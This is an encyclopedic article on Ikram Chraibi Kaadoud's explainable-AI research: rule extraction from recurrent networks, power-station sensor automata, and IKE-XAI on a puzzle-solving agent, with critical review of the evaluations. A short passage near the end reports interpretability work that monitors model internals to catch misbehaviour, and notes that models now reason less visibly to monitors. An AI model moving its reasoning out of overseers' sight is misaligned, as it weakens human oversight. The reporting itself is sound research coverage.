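# Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud: explainable AI research and French writing on responsible AI

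## Career and the ideas behind the research

Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud is a computer engineer and cognitive scientist based in Bordeaux, France. She researches explainable AI (XAI), which aims to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to people. Her doctoral research and the resulting papers concern neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting many numerical connections. She trains such a network on sequences, then extracts readable versions of the rules it has learned. She also writes and teaches in French about trustworthy AI (*IA de confiance*), which is meant to be lawful, ethical and reliable.

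The work combines cognitive science and machine learning because people and neural networks are alike in one respect. Skilled people often cannot state the rules they follow, and a network that performs the same skill contains no statement of them either, only numbers in place of a conventional program's instructions. For both cases, the poster abstract *Modeling Implicit Learning* proposes training a network on sequences of behaviour, analysing it afterwards, and drawing what it has learned as a diagram that a human operator can use.

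### Career

The International Panel on the Information Environment's short biography, *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*, lists a double master's degree in computer engineering and cognitive science, then a PhD in AI. She defended the doctorate, formally in computer science, in Bordeaux on 2 March 2018, having prepared it with Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science, and Algo'Tech, which makes software for electrical drawings. In *Apprentissage de séquences et extraction de règles de réseaux récurrents*, Chraibi Kaadoud (2018) took up a problem that matters to such a company: an experienced designer may be unable to write down the know-how that shows in the order of the components on a diagram.

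From November 2018 to December 2020 she worked at Onepoint, a consulting firm, as an industrial researcher and consultant on AI and cognitive science. In *Ikram C*, her profile on the freelancer marketplace Malt, she gives these dates and describes helping to steer the firm's research division, which included recruiting two researchers and five doctoral students. In one project she applied the question from her thesis to software, using recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory, to recover programmers' expertise from the Java code they had written. She also supervised projects on recognising emotions in images and on well-being at work.

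In January 2021 she began working with IMT Atlantique, an engineering school, in the DECIDE team of its Lab-STICC laboratory in Brest. In *Modeling Implicit Learning*, her slides for a March 2022 seminar at Télécom Paris, Chraibi Kaadoud (2022) gave her title as post-doctoral researcher in XAI. On Malt she lists herself as an external associate researcher for the whole period, up to October 2025, and The Org's company staff directory gives the same title in its entry *Ikram Chraibi Kaadoud*. The slides are the better evidence for 2022, since they date from that year. She was probably a post-doctoral researcher first and kept a looser tie with the team once she had a job elsewhere, but none of these documents shows when her role changed.

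In September 2023, she returned to Inria in Bordeaux as project lead for trustworthy AI at Dihnamic, a European hub that helps industrial firms and local authorities adopt AI. *Vers une IA digne de confiance dans l'expertise humaine et organisationnelle* (Chraibi Kaadoud and Chardron, 2025) lists her affiliation as the Inria centre's service for innovation transfer and partnerships, rather than a research team. Alongside these posts, she has taught AI at Bordeaux INP and the University of Bordeaux, and she has been an editor of Binaire, a computing blog attached to the website of the newspaper *Le Monde*.

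Both the Inria post and the association with IMT Atlantique ended in October 2025. The Org still lists the Inria post as current, but its entry is undated, whereas her own profile gives the month she left. As of June 2026 that profile listed no later employer, and none of the biographies names one. At that time she was offering freelance services, mainly advice on AI strategy and help with science communication, but also supervision of interns and doctoral students.

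### Implicit learning

Psychologists distinguish explicit memory, which people can put into words, from implicit memory, which shows only in what they do. In *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences*, Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre (2019) illustrate explicit memory with someone who has ranked students by comparing their marks and can say exactly how. Their examples of implicit memory are typing and language. People who type series of symbols in which some sequences recur get faster without noticing the repetition. Children learn the grammar of their first language similarly, by repeating and imitating, and speak it correctly without having studied its rules.

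In her 2022 slides, Chraibi Kaadoud lists four characteristics of implicit learning. The learner cannot sort the acquired rules into explicit categories. Rules already acquired affect later reasoning when new ones arrive. Nobody presents examples as right or wrong. The knowledge lies in the order of behaviour over time, so an observer has to look for it in sequences of actions. Because there are no wrong examples, a network that imitates this process would naturally read valid sequences and predict what comes next, rather than sort valid sequences from faulty ones.

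Two laboratory tasks dominate the psychological research, each associated with a different view of what people learn. In the serial reaction time task, people reproduce sequences that contain hidden regularities while the experimenter measures how quickly they respond. A faster response suggests that they have come to associate one symbol with the next. In artificial grammar learning, people study strings that follow hidden rules and then judge whether new strings are valid. Researchers usually assume that these people have learned something like the rules themselves, not only which symbols tend to appear next to each other. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues work mainly in the second tradition, and their training material derives from a grammar that the psychologist Arthur Reber used in experiments on people in the 1960s. The choice of tradition matters because searching for rules inside a learner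 assumes that the learner has something like rules.

In her thesis, Chraibi Kaadoud connects all this to professional expertise. A beginner in a trade follows its rules deliberately. With repetition the choices become automatic, and the expert stops calling the rules to mind. She considers implicit reasoning faster, more robust and less tiring than explicit reasoning, but less flexible. It also gives the expert no access to the rules, which becomes a problem when the expert has to explain a decision or train a successor. A company can write down the concepts of its trade fairly easily, but this expertise is much harder to record.

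A neural network can learn such a skill from examples that experts have produced, but this does not make the skill any more readable. The expert cannot put it into words and the engineer cannot find it in the network's numbers, so the knowledge is, as Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues observe, hidden from everyone involved. This is their main argument for extracting it. If the extraction works, it could give the company information it never had in writing.

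In psychology, the difference between explicit and implicit knowledge depends on awareness, but nothing in this research requires a network to be aware or unaware of anything. The comparison between people and networks applies only to whether the knowledge can be accessed, and later work on AI has focused on that. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* (2026) defines knowledge as explicit when it sits in a medium separate from the agent that produced it, where others can read, cite and revise it, and as implicit when it exists only in a model's parameters or activations. By that definition, a rule extracted from a network is explicit whether or not any mind works in the same way. The programme's more ambitious claim, that it models human implicit learning, needs further evidence. Extracting readable rules from a network shows that they were recoverable from it, but not that a typist or an electrical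 designer stores them in that form.

Making knowledge explicit also has drawbacks. *Toward Knowledge-Centric AI* cites Cyc, a hand-built store of facts that took large investments and remained incomplete. The paper still treats implicit knowledge as indispensable for perception and fluent language. Extracting knowledge from a trained network is attractive partly because most of it doesn't have to be written by hand.

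### The black box

Engineers call a system a black box when they can see its outputs but not the reasons for them. Neural networks with several layers are the standard example. Hidden layers between the input and output each turn what they receive into a new list of numbers. In her slides, Chraibi Kaadoud uses the term "latent space" for the abstract space these lists occupy. This space contains all the features the network has learned, in a form that a machine can process but a person cannot directly interpret. Even the small network in the 2019 paper holds eight of these unlabelled numbers at every step of a sequence.

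This opacity is old, but it began to matter more as the technology became more widely used. *Explainable AI* (Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and Lenca, 2021) attributes the recent activity in the field mainly to the spread of black-box models such as neural networks. *Vers l'XAI sémantique* (Bollaert and Coppin, 2024), from the same laboratory, Lab-STICC, points to the growing use of AI where the economic, social or safety stakes are high.

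Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues give several reasons for wanting to see inside a neural network. One is to compare it with a conventional algorithm whose steps are known. A more important one is that people in critical domains must check that an automatic decision is based on valid cues and not on an accident of the training data. The researchers also want to make discoveries. For example, if a hospital program rated a patient's risk as high, and doctors learned that long use of a particular antidepressant had weighed heavily in the score, they could review the prescription. The score alone would not have prompted them to do so. They would still have to establish whether the drug causes the risk or is only correlated with it, since the program has learned only correlations.

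### Interpretability and explainability

Chraibi Kaadoud distinguishes interpretability from explainability, though many people use the words interchangeably. In the 2019 paper, interpretability is the capacity to break down all the inner mechanisms of the black box, without necessarily understanding them. Explainability also requires that people fully understand how it works and can convey this in terms humans can follow. By these definitions, a network that monitors a power plant could be interpretable because an engineer can trace every number through it, yet the engineer might still have no explanation to give the plant's operator.

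On this view, an explanation requires an interpretable model but also depends on its purpose, the person who has to decide, and the situation. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues address only interpretability, the technical half, and leave the audience aside. Chraibi Kaadoud gives the audience more attention in the 2022 slides, using a definition of explainability from a 2020 survey by Arrieta and colleagues. They define an explainable AI as one that gives a particular audience details or reasons that make its functioning clear or easy to understand. This definition is less demanding than the 2019 wording because nobody has to understand the black box fully. Since it is tied to a particular audience, an explanation that is good enough for a maintenance technician may not be good enough for a regulator.

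The claim that explanation requires an interpretable model is open to question. Some methods feed a network many inputs, record its outputs, and build a simpler model that behaves the same way, without examining the network's inner mechanisms. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre themselves describe such methods in *Knowledge extraction from the learning of sequences* (2021), the journal version of the 2019 paper. If the simpler model helps a user understand a decision, it is hard to see why it should not count as an explanation, even though the original network remains opaque. The simpler model may match the network's outputs but misdescribe how the network reaches them. That is a reason to prefer examining the inner mechanisms, but it does not make doing so necessary for an explanation.

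Researchers do not agree on what the two terms mean. Many reserve "interpretable" for models simple enough to read directly, such as a short decision tree, and use "explainable" for opaque models that need a separate method to explain them. By that convention, much of what Chraibi Kaadoud calls interpretability would count as explainability. The slides credit the 2019 definition of interpretability to Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, but in their 2017 paper those two use the word for the ability to explain or present something in terms a human can understand, which is close to her definition of explainability. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues complained in 2019 that the literature often mixes the two concepts, and *Classifying XAI Methods to Resolve Conceptual Ambiguity* (2025) is another attempt to sort them out. In *The explainability of AI in the era of deep learning*, CNIL, the French data-protection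 authority, also finds an extremely wide range of methods and no consensus on any of them after more than ten years of research.

### Post-hoc, local and global

Chraibi Kaadoud's doctoral line of research is post-hoc, meaning that she explains a model after it has been trained rather than building one that people can read from the start. A post-hoc method leaves the trained model unchanged, so a company can in principle apply one to a network it already uses. In the journal version, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues distinguish pedagogical methods, which use only a network's inputs and outputs, from decompositional methods, which derive rules from its hidden layers. They chose a decompositional method and record the hidden layer's activity while the trained network processes test sequences.

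Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A local explanation gives the reasons for one decision, such as why a program refused a particular loan or expected a particular component to come next on a diagram. A global explanation describes the logic of the whole model, for example by replacing a complicated network with a simple formula that gives roughly the same results. The two can differ because a factor that decides one unusual case may hardly matter in others. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues hope to provide both kinds of explanation with a single diagram of states joined by labelled arrows. A reader can follow one path through it to explain a single prediction, or use the whole diagram as a stand-in for the network, though only for a specific set of data.

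A stand-in of this kind is usually an approximation, which according to the 2019 paper can give an intuition rather than the full knowledge. In a talk announced by SCAI, the Sorbonne's centre for AI, the researcher Caroline Mazini Rodrigues observes more generally that explanations highly faithful to a model are often hard to interpret, while simpler ones may not accurately reflect its reasoning. A diagram extracted from a network can follow the network more closely if it has more states, but it is easier to read with fewer.

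## Extracting rules from a recurrent network, 2017–2022

### The problem in electrical drawing

Electrical engineering has detailed national and international norms, but none covers how to organise the diagram of an installation. Engineers share the basic symbols, but each company arranges its diagrams according to its own experience. The result is usually a PDF booklet, sometimes hundreds of pages long, in which the company's know-how is implicit. Chraibi Kaadoud, Rougier and Alexandre first set out to extract this know-how without a neural network. Their 2017 paper, *Implicit knowledge extraction and structuration from electrical diagrams*, combines graph and text analysis with clustering, which groups similar items, to turn a company's raw documents into a structured view of its diagrams.

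For her thesis, *Apprentissage de séquences et extraction de règles de réseaux récurrents*, Chraibi Kaadoud turned to the order of the components. She treated a chain of components like a sentence in a language whose grammar nobody has written down. She considered electrical drawing a good place to start because it is more constrained and allows fewer combinations than a task like planning a route.

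She tried two recurrent networks. The older type, the Elman network, has a small memory in which recent symbols soon overwrite earlier ones, so it copes badly with rules that link distant parts of a sequence. The other, the LSTM (long short-term memory), protects its memory with gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. At each step *t*, a memory cell computes

s(t) = f(t) · s(t−1) + i(t) · g(t)

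where *s* is the cell's memory and *g* the incoming signal. The forget gate *f* sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate *i* how much of the new signal enters. An output gate then sets how much of the memory the cell passes on to the rest of the network. The extraction method uses only these outputs.

### Grammars with a known answer

There is no known set of correct rules for a company's drawing habits against which to check extracted rules, so Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues developed the method on artificial sequences whose rules they knew but did not give to the network. Most earlier work of this kind used strings of 0s and 1s. The team preferred the Reber grammar, which has seven letters, because a designer also chooses among many components.

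The Reber grammar is a diagram of six nodes joined by arrows, each carrying a letter. Every sequence begins with B and ends with E. In between, the generator picks one of two arrows at each node with equal probability and adds that arrow's letter to the sequence. BTXSE and BPVVE are valid, but BPSE is not.

In the embedded Reber grammar, each sequence starts with B followed by T or P, continues with a complete Reber sequence, and ends with the same T or P followed by E. BTBPVVETE is therefore valid, but BTBPVVEPE is not. To predict the second-to-last letter, a network has to retain the second letter across an inner sequence of unpredictable length. The researchers also trained a network on a continuous version of the grammar, in streams of 100,000 symbols, but extracted no automata from it.

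### From hidden values to a diagram

The network is tiny, with 424 weights and a hidden layer of eight memory cells. It receives one symbol at a time and estimates the probability of each possible next symbol. After training, the researchers feed it new valid sequences and record the outputs of the eight cells at every step. Each set of eight outputs is a hidden pattern. The sequence BTXSE yields four patterns, labelled B0, T1, X2 and S3 after the symbol and the time step. The final E yields none because the network predicts it but does not receive it as input.

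A standard algorithm called k-means then sorts the patterns into *k* groups so that the patterns within each group are close together. The researcher chooses *k* in advance. Each group becomes a state in the finite-state automaton, the diagram whose labelled arrows show which sequences are allowed. The assumption is that nearby patterns represent the same situation in a sequence.

The program draws the arrows by going through the patterns in order and connecting each pattern's state to the next one's. In the paper's example, five patterns fall into groups 0, 3, 2, 2 and 0. The letters in the table follow Chraibi Kaadoud's 2022 slides, which work through a diagram of the same shape.

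| Time step | Symbol | Group | Arrow | Long label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 0 | start → 0 | a0 |
| 1 | b | 3 | 0 → 3 | b1 |
| 2 | c | 2 | 3 → 2 | c2 |
| 3 | d | 2 | 2 → 2 | d3 |
| 4 | e | 0 | 2 → 0 | e4 |

Two consecutive patterns in group 2 produce a loop, and the last arrow returns to an existing state. Five patterns therefore need only three states besides the start.

The researchers added the labels to an algorithm that Omlin and Giles published in 1996. A long label gives the symbol and the time step, and an arrow that the network uses repeatedly keeps all of its labels, so a reader can trace what happened at a particular moment in a particular sequence. A short label omits the time step, which makes the diagram easier to compare with the original grammar.

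The last operation, minimisation, removes redundant states. If a state has two arrows with the same symbol, the program first converts the diagram into a deterministic automaton, in which each state has at most one arrow per symbol. It then marks every pair of states in which only one can end a sequence. Next, it marks any pair from which some symbol leads to an already marked pair, and repeats this until it finds no more. The two states of an unmarked pair allow exactly the same continuations, so the program merges them.

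### Results on the artificial grammars

For each of the two grammars, the researchers trained a network on 200,000 valid sequences and ran ten tests with 20,000 more. They extracted automata from 5,000 hidden patterns at a time, with *k* between 6 and 500. To test an automaton on a sequence, they followed its arrows symbol by symbol and rejected the sequence if no arrow matched. They also rejected it if the place where it ended had no arrow labelled B, the symbol that begins a new sequence.

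They judged the grouping separately, with the silhouette coefficient. For each pattern, this is (b − a) divided by the larger of *a* and *b*, where *a* is the pattern's average distance to the other members of its group and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. A value near 1 means that the pattern fits its group well, a value near 0 that it lies on the border between two groups, and a negative value that it probably belongs in another group.

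| Grammar | Number of groups | Average silhouette | Valid sequences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reber | above 50 | above 0.80 | 70–100% |
| Reber | above 100 | above 0.875 | 85–100% |
| Embedded Reber | above 50 | above 0.75 | 85–100% |
| Embedded Reber | above 100 | above 0.825 | 87–100% |

The paper's discussion gives a higher figure, with acceptance above 80% on both grammars once *k* exceeds 50. The 2019 preprint contains the same discrepancy, and the poster abstract repeats the 80% figure. The lower bound of 70% is safer to quote because it comes from the results.

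### A test with valid sequences only

These percentages measure only the share of valid sequences that an automaton accepts. An automaton with a single state and a loop for every letter would accept any sequence and so score 100%.

The journal version has the same gap. A figure caption describes validation with both valid and non-valid sequences, but according to the method section, the automata received only valid ones because the network had learned from valid examples alone. The 2022 slides also state that there was "No validation using positive and negative examples". The network's training is a weak reason for leaving out the check, since the researchers had already generated 130,000 invalid sequences for each test of the network itself and could have run the automata on them too.

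On that test, the network accepted more than 99% of valid sequences and rejected more than 99% of invalid ones. This is good evidence that it learned the grammars, though most of the invalid sequences were probably easy to reject because they were random strings of the right letters, such as BTPPPPPE. A sequence with only one wrong letter would be harder to reject.

The omission matters most for the embedded grammar. An automaton needs two copies of the inner grammar to enforce the matching letters, one for sequences that start with BT and one for those that start with BP. If the clustering merges the copies, the automaton still accepts every valid sequence, but it also accepts the invalid sequence BTBPVVEPE, which starts with BT and ends with PE. It has then lost the rule that makes this grammar hard. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues write that an automaton which accepts a full sequence also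 respects the long-term dependencies of the original grammar, but accepting valid sequences does not establish this.

Even as a measure of acceptance, the scores are less impressive than they look. About 700 Reber sequences are enough to produce 5,000 patterns. Because short sequences recur often, a list of those 700 would contain about 88% of new sequences drawn using the grammar's probabilities. For the embedded grammar, the equivalent list of about 450 sequences would contain about 80%. Memorising the sample would therefore score within the reported range on the Reber grammar and only slightly below it on the embedded one.

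The 70% score at the lower end is also odd. Each recorded sequence traces a path through the diagram, so the automaton should accept at least the sequences it came from. The score suggests that a later step, perhaps the conversion to a deterministic automaton or the procedure for following arrows, lost some valid paths. The paper doesn't discuss this.

Stricter tests existed at the time. In *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained five types of recurrent network on seven small grammars of 0s and 1s, and ran 130 extractions for every combination. They measured how accurately the extracted automata sorted valid strings from invalid ones, and how often they were identical to the grammar's true automaton. The second comparison is possible because any grammar of this type has exactly one smallest deterministic automaton,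 and it would also have worked for the Reber grammars.

Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues cite that study's finding that extraction failed for LSTMs, and present their method as the solution. They attribute their success to using only the output activity of the cells. But Wang and colleagues also define an LSTM's hidden vector as the output of its cells, so both teams appear to have clustered the same quantity. The studies differ more clearly in the number of clusters and in how they tested the automata. Wang and colleagues used between 3 and 15 clusters, while Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues allowed 500. Wang and colleagues also penalised an automaton for accepting invalid strings. Without a test that penalises this error, the claim that LSTM outputs allow extraction of a "fully accurate" automaton goes beyond the evidence, although the published diagrams do show recognisable fragments of the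 original grammars.

### Precision against readability

Raising *k* makes the automata accept more valid sequences but makes extraction slower. Extraction took minutes on a laptop with 50 groups, but days or even weeks near 400 groups, where the silhouette coefficient peaked.

Both the silhouette and the acceptance rate were lowest when the number of groups matched the number of nodes in the original grammar, 6 for the Reber grammar and 14 for the embedded one. This is probably because the hidden values depend on the route taken as well as on the current position, so one node can correspond to several clusters of patterns that lie far apart.

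Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues describe *k* as a cursor that the user sets according to the level of detail needed, and accept that greater accuracy means less generality. Generality is lost because the network starts every sequence with an empty memory, so two sequences that begin alike produce identical patterns until they diverge. With several hundred groups, nearly every distinct beginning can have its own state, and the diagram becomes a catalogue of the sample. This may also be why the silhouette coefficient peaks so high, since a group of identical patterns is perfectly compact. If so, the coefficient is a poor guide to the number of states in the underlying rules.

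The high-scoring automata are different from those in the paper's readable diagrams. Most of its illustrations for the Reber grammars use 9 or 10 groups and between 15 and 33 patterns, which cover a handful of sequences. Two more, with 6 and 14 groups, show automata that failed. The scores come from automata with many more groups and 5,000 patterns. The paper shows none of these larger automata and doesn't report how many states they had after minimisation. That number would be informative because an automaton that had captured the grammar exactly would shrink to the grammar's minimal size, whatever the value of *k*, which would largely remove the conflict between precision and readability.

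Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues suggest extracting a small diagram for each of several subsets of data and comparing the diagrams to see which rules the network applies to each subset. She has since adapted the general approach to a learning agent, in *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI*, and to industrial measurements, in *Automata-based Explainable Representation for a Complex System of Multivariate Times Series* (2022).

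### Back to the electrical diagrams

The researchers then applied the method to the problem that had prompted it. They took three diagrams of similar installations, with 25 different components between them. According to the slides, the diagrams were 30, 31 and 86 pages long, and the team derived a grammar from them by hand and had it approved by experts at Algo'Tech. They used this grammar to produce 200,000 sequences for training and 20,000 for testing. The network's accuracy exceeded 99%.

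Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues extracted an automaton with 40 states from the first 93 time steps, with *k* set to 41. No written grammar of the trade existed for comparison, so they showed the automaton to experts, who found it meaningful and recognised in it a large part of their knowledge of how components connect. The researchers conclude that a single page could summarise a diagram of several hundred pages. They give no score for the experts' judgement and call the results preliminary.

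The experts' approval is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the training sequences came from a grammar that specialists had already checked. Finding their knowledge in the automaton shows that the network and the extraction preserved some of it, but not that the method can discover rules nobody had stated. The automaton is also close to a direct record of the patterns, with 93 of them spread over about 40 states, or little more than two per state.

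The paper is inconsistent about whether the method captures the engineers' unspoken habits, the original target. In the results section, the team writes that a designer's choice of component also depends on habit, and that they had not been able to explore whether the method captures this. In the discussion, they write that the extracted rules did contain such habits, and cite the 2017 paper and the thesis. A convincing test would be to train a network on sequences taken directly from many of one company's diagrams, extract rules that the company's designers had not supplied, and ask the designers to tell those rules from plausible false ones.

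### Complete explanations of larger models

Extraction of this kind depends on the network and its alphabet being small. The Reber grammar has 7 symbols and the electrical one 25, whereas a large language model has a vocabulary of tens of thousands of word fragments or more. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the main ways of building an automaton become very slow as the alphabet grows, including both methods that query a network from outside and those that search its hidden states systematically. Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues record only the transitions that occur, which takes less computation, but the resulting diagram covers only the sequences in the sample.

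Researchers on large models have pursued a similar goal by other means, breaking a network into understandable components and working out how these interact to produce its behaviour. This was long the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Jack Lindsey, 2026) explains that over the previous year the team moved towards work that can help AI safety immediately or within 18 months, and also took up new research that describes a model's thinking at different levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Neel Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes its move from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific problems directly.

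Both teams still look inside models. Lindsey argues that this is becoming more urgent because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which leaves less for a human or a monitoring program to read. His team examines internal activity to investigate particular incidents and to catch misbehaviour as it happens. In Chraibi Kaadoud's terms, these are closer to local explanations than to the global explanation an extracted automaton is meant to provide.

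## Explanations for a particular audience, 2021–2022

The work on LSTMs left open who would read an extracted automaton and how they would use it. Chraibi Kaadoud took up these questions at IMT Atlantique, still using automata as her main tool. She applied them to sensor readings from a power station and to the moves of a program learning to solve a puzzle.

### The narrative review

She began with a literature survey, written with two colleagues from the DECIDE team, associate professor Lina Fahed and professor Philippe Lenca. They presented the survey, *Explainable AI*, in August 2021 at a workshop on modelling and reasoning in context. They examined links that nobody had spelled out between XAI and other areas of research.

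The review covers two such areas, research on knowledge and representation learning. Research on knowledge includes knowledge discovery (finding patterns in data) and knowledge representation (storing knowledge in a usable form, such as a graph or a set of rules). In representation learning, a program such as a neural network works out its own features from raw data. Chraibi Kaadoud's extraction method draws on both areas, since it finds groups in a representation that the LSTM has learned and turns them into a diagram. *Explainable AI* concludes that researchers who want to make black boxes more transparent should take more from past and recent work in these areas.

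This is a narrative review, so the authors chose the literature by their own judgement. In a systematic review, the authors fix the search terms and selection criteria in advance and report what they excluded, so that others can repeat the search. A narrative review is better for connecting fields that use different vocabularies. A keyword search for "explainable AI" would miss older work with the same aim, such as a 1974 program that advised doctors on antimicrobial drugs, which Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues mention in their later paper on the power station.

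The drawback is that readers cannot tell how representative the chosen papers are. The advice to borrow more from neighbouring fields implies that XAI borrows too little, which even well-chosen examples cannot establish. Showing this would require a count, such as how many XAI papers from a given period cite research on knowledge representation.

### Turning sensor readings into states

The power station burns coal and gas to produce steam for generating electricity. Its five boilers and other equipment have 377 sensors that take a reading every ten minutes. The 2022 conference paper describes three years of readings, but *XR-CSB*, the French slides on the same work (Chraibi Kaadoud, Fahed and colleagues, 2022), describes four. The published results concern 92 sensors on one boiler. The data had no labels for the boiler's condition, so the researchers needed a method that could find its states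 without them.

Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues group moments in time by their sensor readings, a method they call vertical clustering. Programs that cluster time series usually compare whole series instead, which groups sensors with similar curves. The team first rescales each sensor's readings using their mean and standard deviation, because the sensors use different units. K-means then groups moments with similar sets of readings, regardless of when they occurred, and each group is treated as one state of the boiler. The team chose the number of groups with domain experts so that the result would be easy to follow, although the silhouette coefficient can also guide this choice.

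An automaton then records the changes of state, using the algorithm from the LSTM work. If six consecutive readings fall into states 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the automaton has two nodes besides the start, with an arrow in each direction between them. State 0 has a loop of weight 2, and state 1 has a loop of weight 1. The diagram shows which changes happened but not their order, so the researchers also "unfold" it into a timeline of 30 minutes in state 0, 20 minutes in state 1, then 10 minutes in state 0.

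They can add three numbers to each stay in a state. Average speed measures how fast the values change, average velocity also includes the direction of change, and average acceleration measures how fast the speed changes.

With fewer than 40 states, the method processes a day of readings from the 92 sensors in 1.25 seconds. With seven states, it takes about 20 minutes to process more than two years of readings. The researchers consider these times reasonable because the station's technicians write a report only every eight hours.

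The paper describes clustering the full list of readings, but it also mentions averaging the rescaled values when there is more than one sensor. It doesn't make clear whether the clustering uses this average or only the three added figures do. This could matter a great deal in the 92-sensor case, because opposite movements cancel out in an average. If the clustering uses it, a moment when one sensor is far above its mean and another equally far below would look the same as a moment when both are normal, and an operator would probably want to tell them apart.

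### What thirteen employees preferred

The researchers produced four versions of the diagram and sent a questionnaire to two IT companies. Company 1 works with data from the power station. Its six respondents were four data scientists, a machine-learning engineer and an operations manager. Company 2 develops websites and interfaces for data-management tools. None of its seven respondents had experience with complex systems, but six had worked on interface design and user experience for more than a year. Both groups judged the diagrams for a single sensor with a flat curve, the same sensor with a varying curve, and all 92 sensors of the boiler.

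| Version | Content | Company 1 | Company 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Automaton with loops, darker arrows for higher weights | Unconvincing | Clear at first, less so with more nodes |
| b | Timeline of states with times and durations | Intuitive, worth merging with d | Mostly neutral |
| c | Timeline with the three added figures | Interesting but limited | Most useful |
| d | Timeline of coloured rectangles, longer for longer stays | Most interesting | Clearest about time |

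From these answers, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues conclude that newcomers to a subject want more information about the system, while people who know it seem not to need the extra figures. That is plausible, but the participants from the two companies also have different professions. Interface designers may like version c for reasons unrelated to how well they know boilers. With six people from one company and seven from the other, the study cannot separate these explanations.

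The respondents agreed more closely about size. Both companies said a readable diagram could have at most 5 to 10 nodes. By that standard, the automaton that the earlier team extracted from electrical diagrams, with *k* set to 41, is far too big, although the people who read it were experts in their field. Company 1 also thought that a system becomes hard to analyse beyond 10 to 15 sensors, and the third case had 92.

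The researchers define a representation as intelligible to the degree that an expert can predict how a change in a sensor's values will change the state of the system. The questionnaire did not ask respondents to make such predictions, and the reported answers concern which diagrams they found representative or useful. The respondents also worked for software companies, so the study provides little evidence about whether a technician at the station could use the diagrams during a shift.

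In the slides, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues criticise their own procedure. They designed the diagrams and chose the added figures based on the data rather than the needs of the audience. They involved the experts only at the end, and the experts had expressed no need for an explanation. The team concludes that an XAI project should include its target audience from the early stages.

The researchers had also withheld the purpose of the work from the respondents to avoid biasing them. This was sensible, but it makes the answers harder to interpret. Someone who doesn't know what a diagram is for can say whether it looks clear, but can hardly judge whether it explains what they need to know.

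### An agent learns the Tower of Hanoi

The other 2022 project was for an audience of researchers who study learning. Chraibi Kaadoud worked on it with Adrien Bennetot, Barbara Mawhin, Vicky Charisi and Natalia Díaz-Rodríguez. Bennetot and Díaz-Rodríguez had also co-written the 2020 survey that defines explainability in relation to an audience, according to *Adrien Bennetot*, a publication list from the Paris robotics institute ISIR. The group called its method IKE-XAI, short for Implicit Knowledge Extraction with eXplainable Artificial Intelligence.

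The task is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that psychologists use to study how children solve problems. The player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* reports experiments with three, four and six disks, for which the shortest solutions take 7, 15 and 63 moves.

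The method has three steps. In the first, a program learns the puzzle by Q-learning, a form of trial and error. It keeps a score Q(s, a) for making move *a* in position *s*. After each move, the standard version of the algorithm updates the score:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here *r* is the reward for the move, *s′* is the new position, and the maximum is the best score available from there. The number γ sets how much future rewards count, and α sets how far each experience changes the old score. If only the final move earns a reward, its value gradually spreads back to the moves that lead up to it.

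In the second step, the researchers train an LSTM on the agent's sequences of moves. In the third, they extract automata from the LSTM with the rule-extraction algorithm described earlier. They do this for several stages of the agent's training, so they can compare its earlier and later strategies.

As the agent needed fewer moves on average, the number of nodes in the automata and the weights of their arrows also changed, then eventually stabilised. The researchers identify the agent's "Aha!" moment with a marked change in its behaviour, which appears as a significant change in the automata followed by stabilisation. The journal abstract of *Explaining Aha! moments in artificial agents through IKE-XAI* describes this moment as the point from which the representation is stable and the agent no longer learns.

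Researchers could read the agent's scores directly instead of using an LSTM, since three disks allow only 27 positions, each with two or three legal moves. The group uses the LSTM because the method should also work when researchers can see only behaviour, as when a person interacts with a machine. In principle, they could apply the same procedure to a child's moves. Even then, it would be useful to draw a diagram directly from the recorded moves and check whether the LSTM adds anything.

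Stabilisation is also an ambiguous sign. Programmers often make a Q-learning agent try fewer random moves as training goes on, so its behaviour can settle down partly for that reason. In the original extraction method, the number of nodes depends on how many groups the researcher chooses, so comparing it between stages is meaningful only if the researcher uses the same rule to choose the number of groups each time.

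The term "Aha!" moment raises a further problem. *On Children's Exploration, Aha! Moments and Explanations in Model Building*, a separate 2022 workshop paper by Charisi, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, including three of the IKE-XAI researchers, defines it more strictly, as a sudden change in how the solver represents the problem. The paper gives the example of one child from a study of 20 children aged five to seven. At a certain point, most of the child's moves became optimal and faster. The child had started to resist the move that seems to bring the goal closer but makes the puzzle harder to finish.

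Charisi and colleagues also look at whether children plan aloud, give reasons and reflect on what they have done. They note that developers usually detect the equivalent moment in a learning program from a curve that levels off, and that such changes do not always clearly match changes in a child's behaviour. IKE-XAI gives more detail than a curve because it shows how the strategy changed. But an automaton that stops changing is evidence only that learning has ended, which can happen without any sudden insight.

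### Who asks, and why

Both 2022 projects support the view that a good explanation depends on who asks for it and why. In the French slides, Chraibi Kaadoud and colleagues write that interpretability focuses on data and models, while explainability focuses on the public and the context. Interpretability serves people with technical knowledge who want to see how a model's behaviour changes with its inputs or parameters. Explainability can serve anyone, including decision-makers and newcomers. An explanation has to be self-contained and accessible to its audience, given their question and what they already know about the field.

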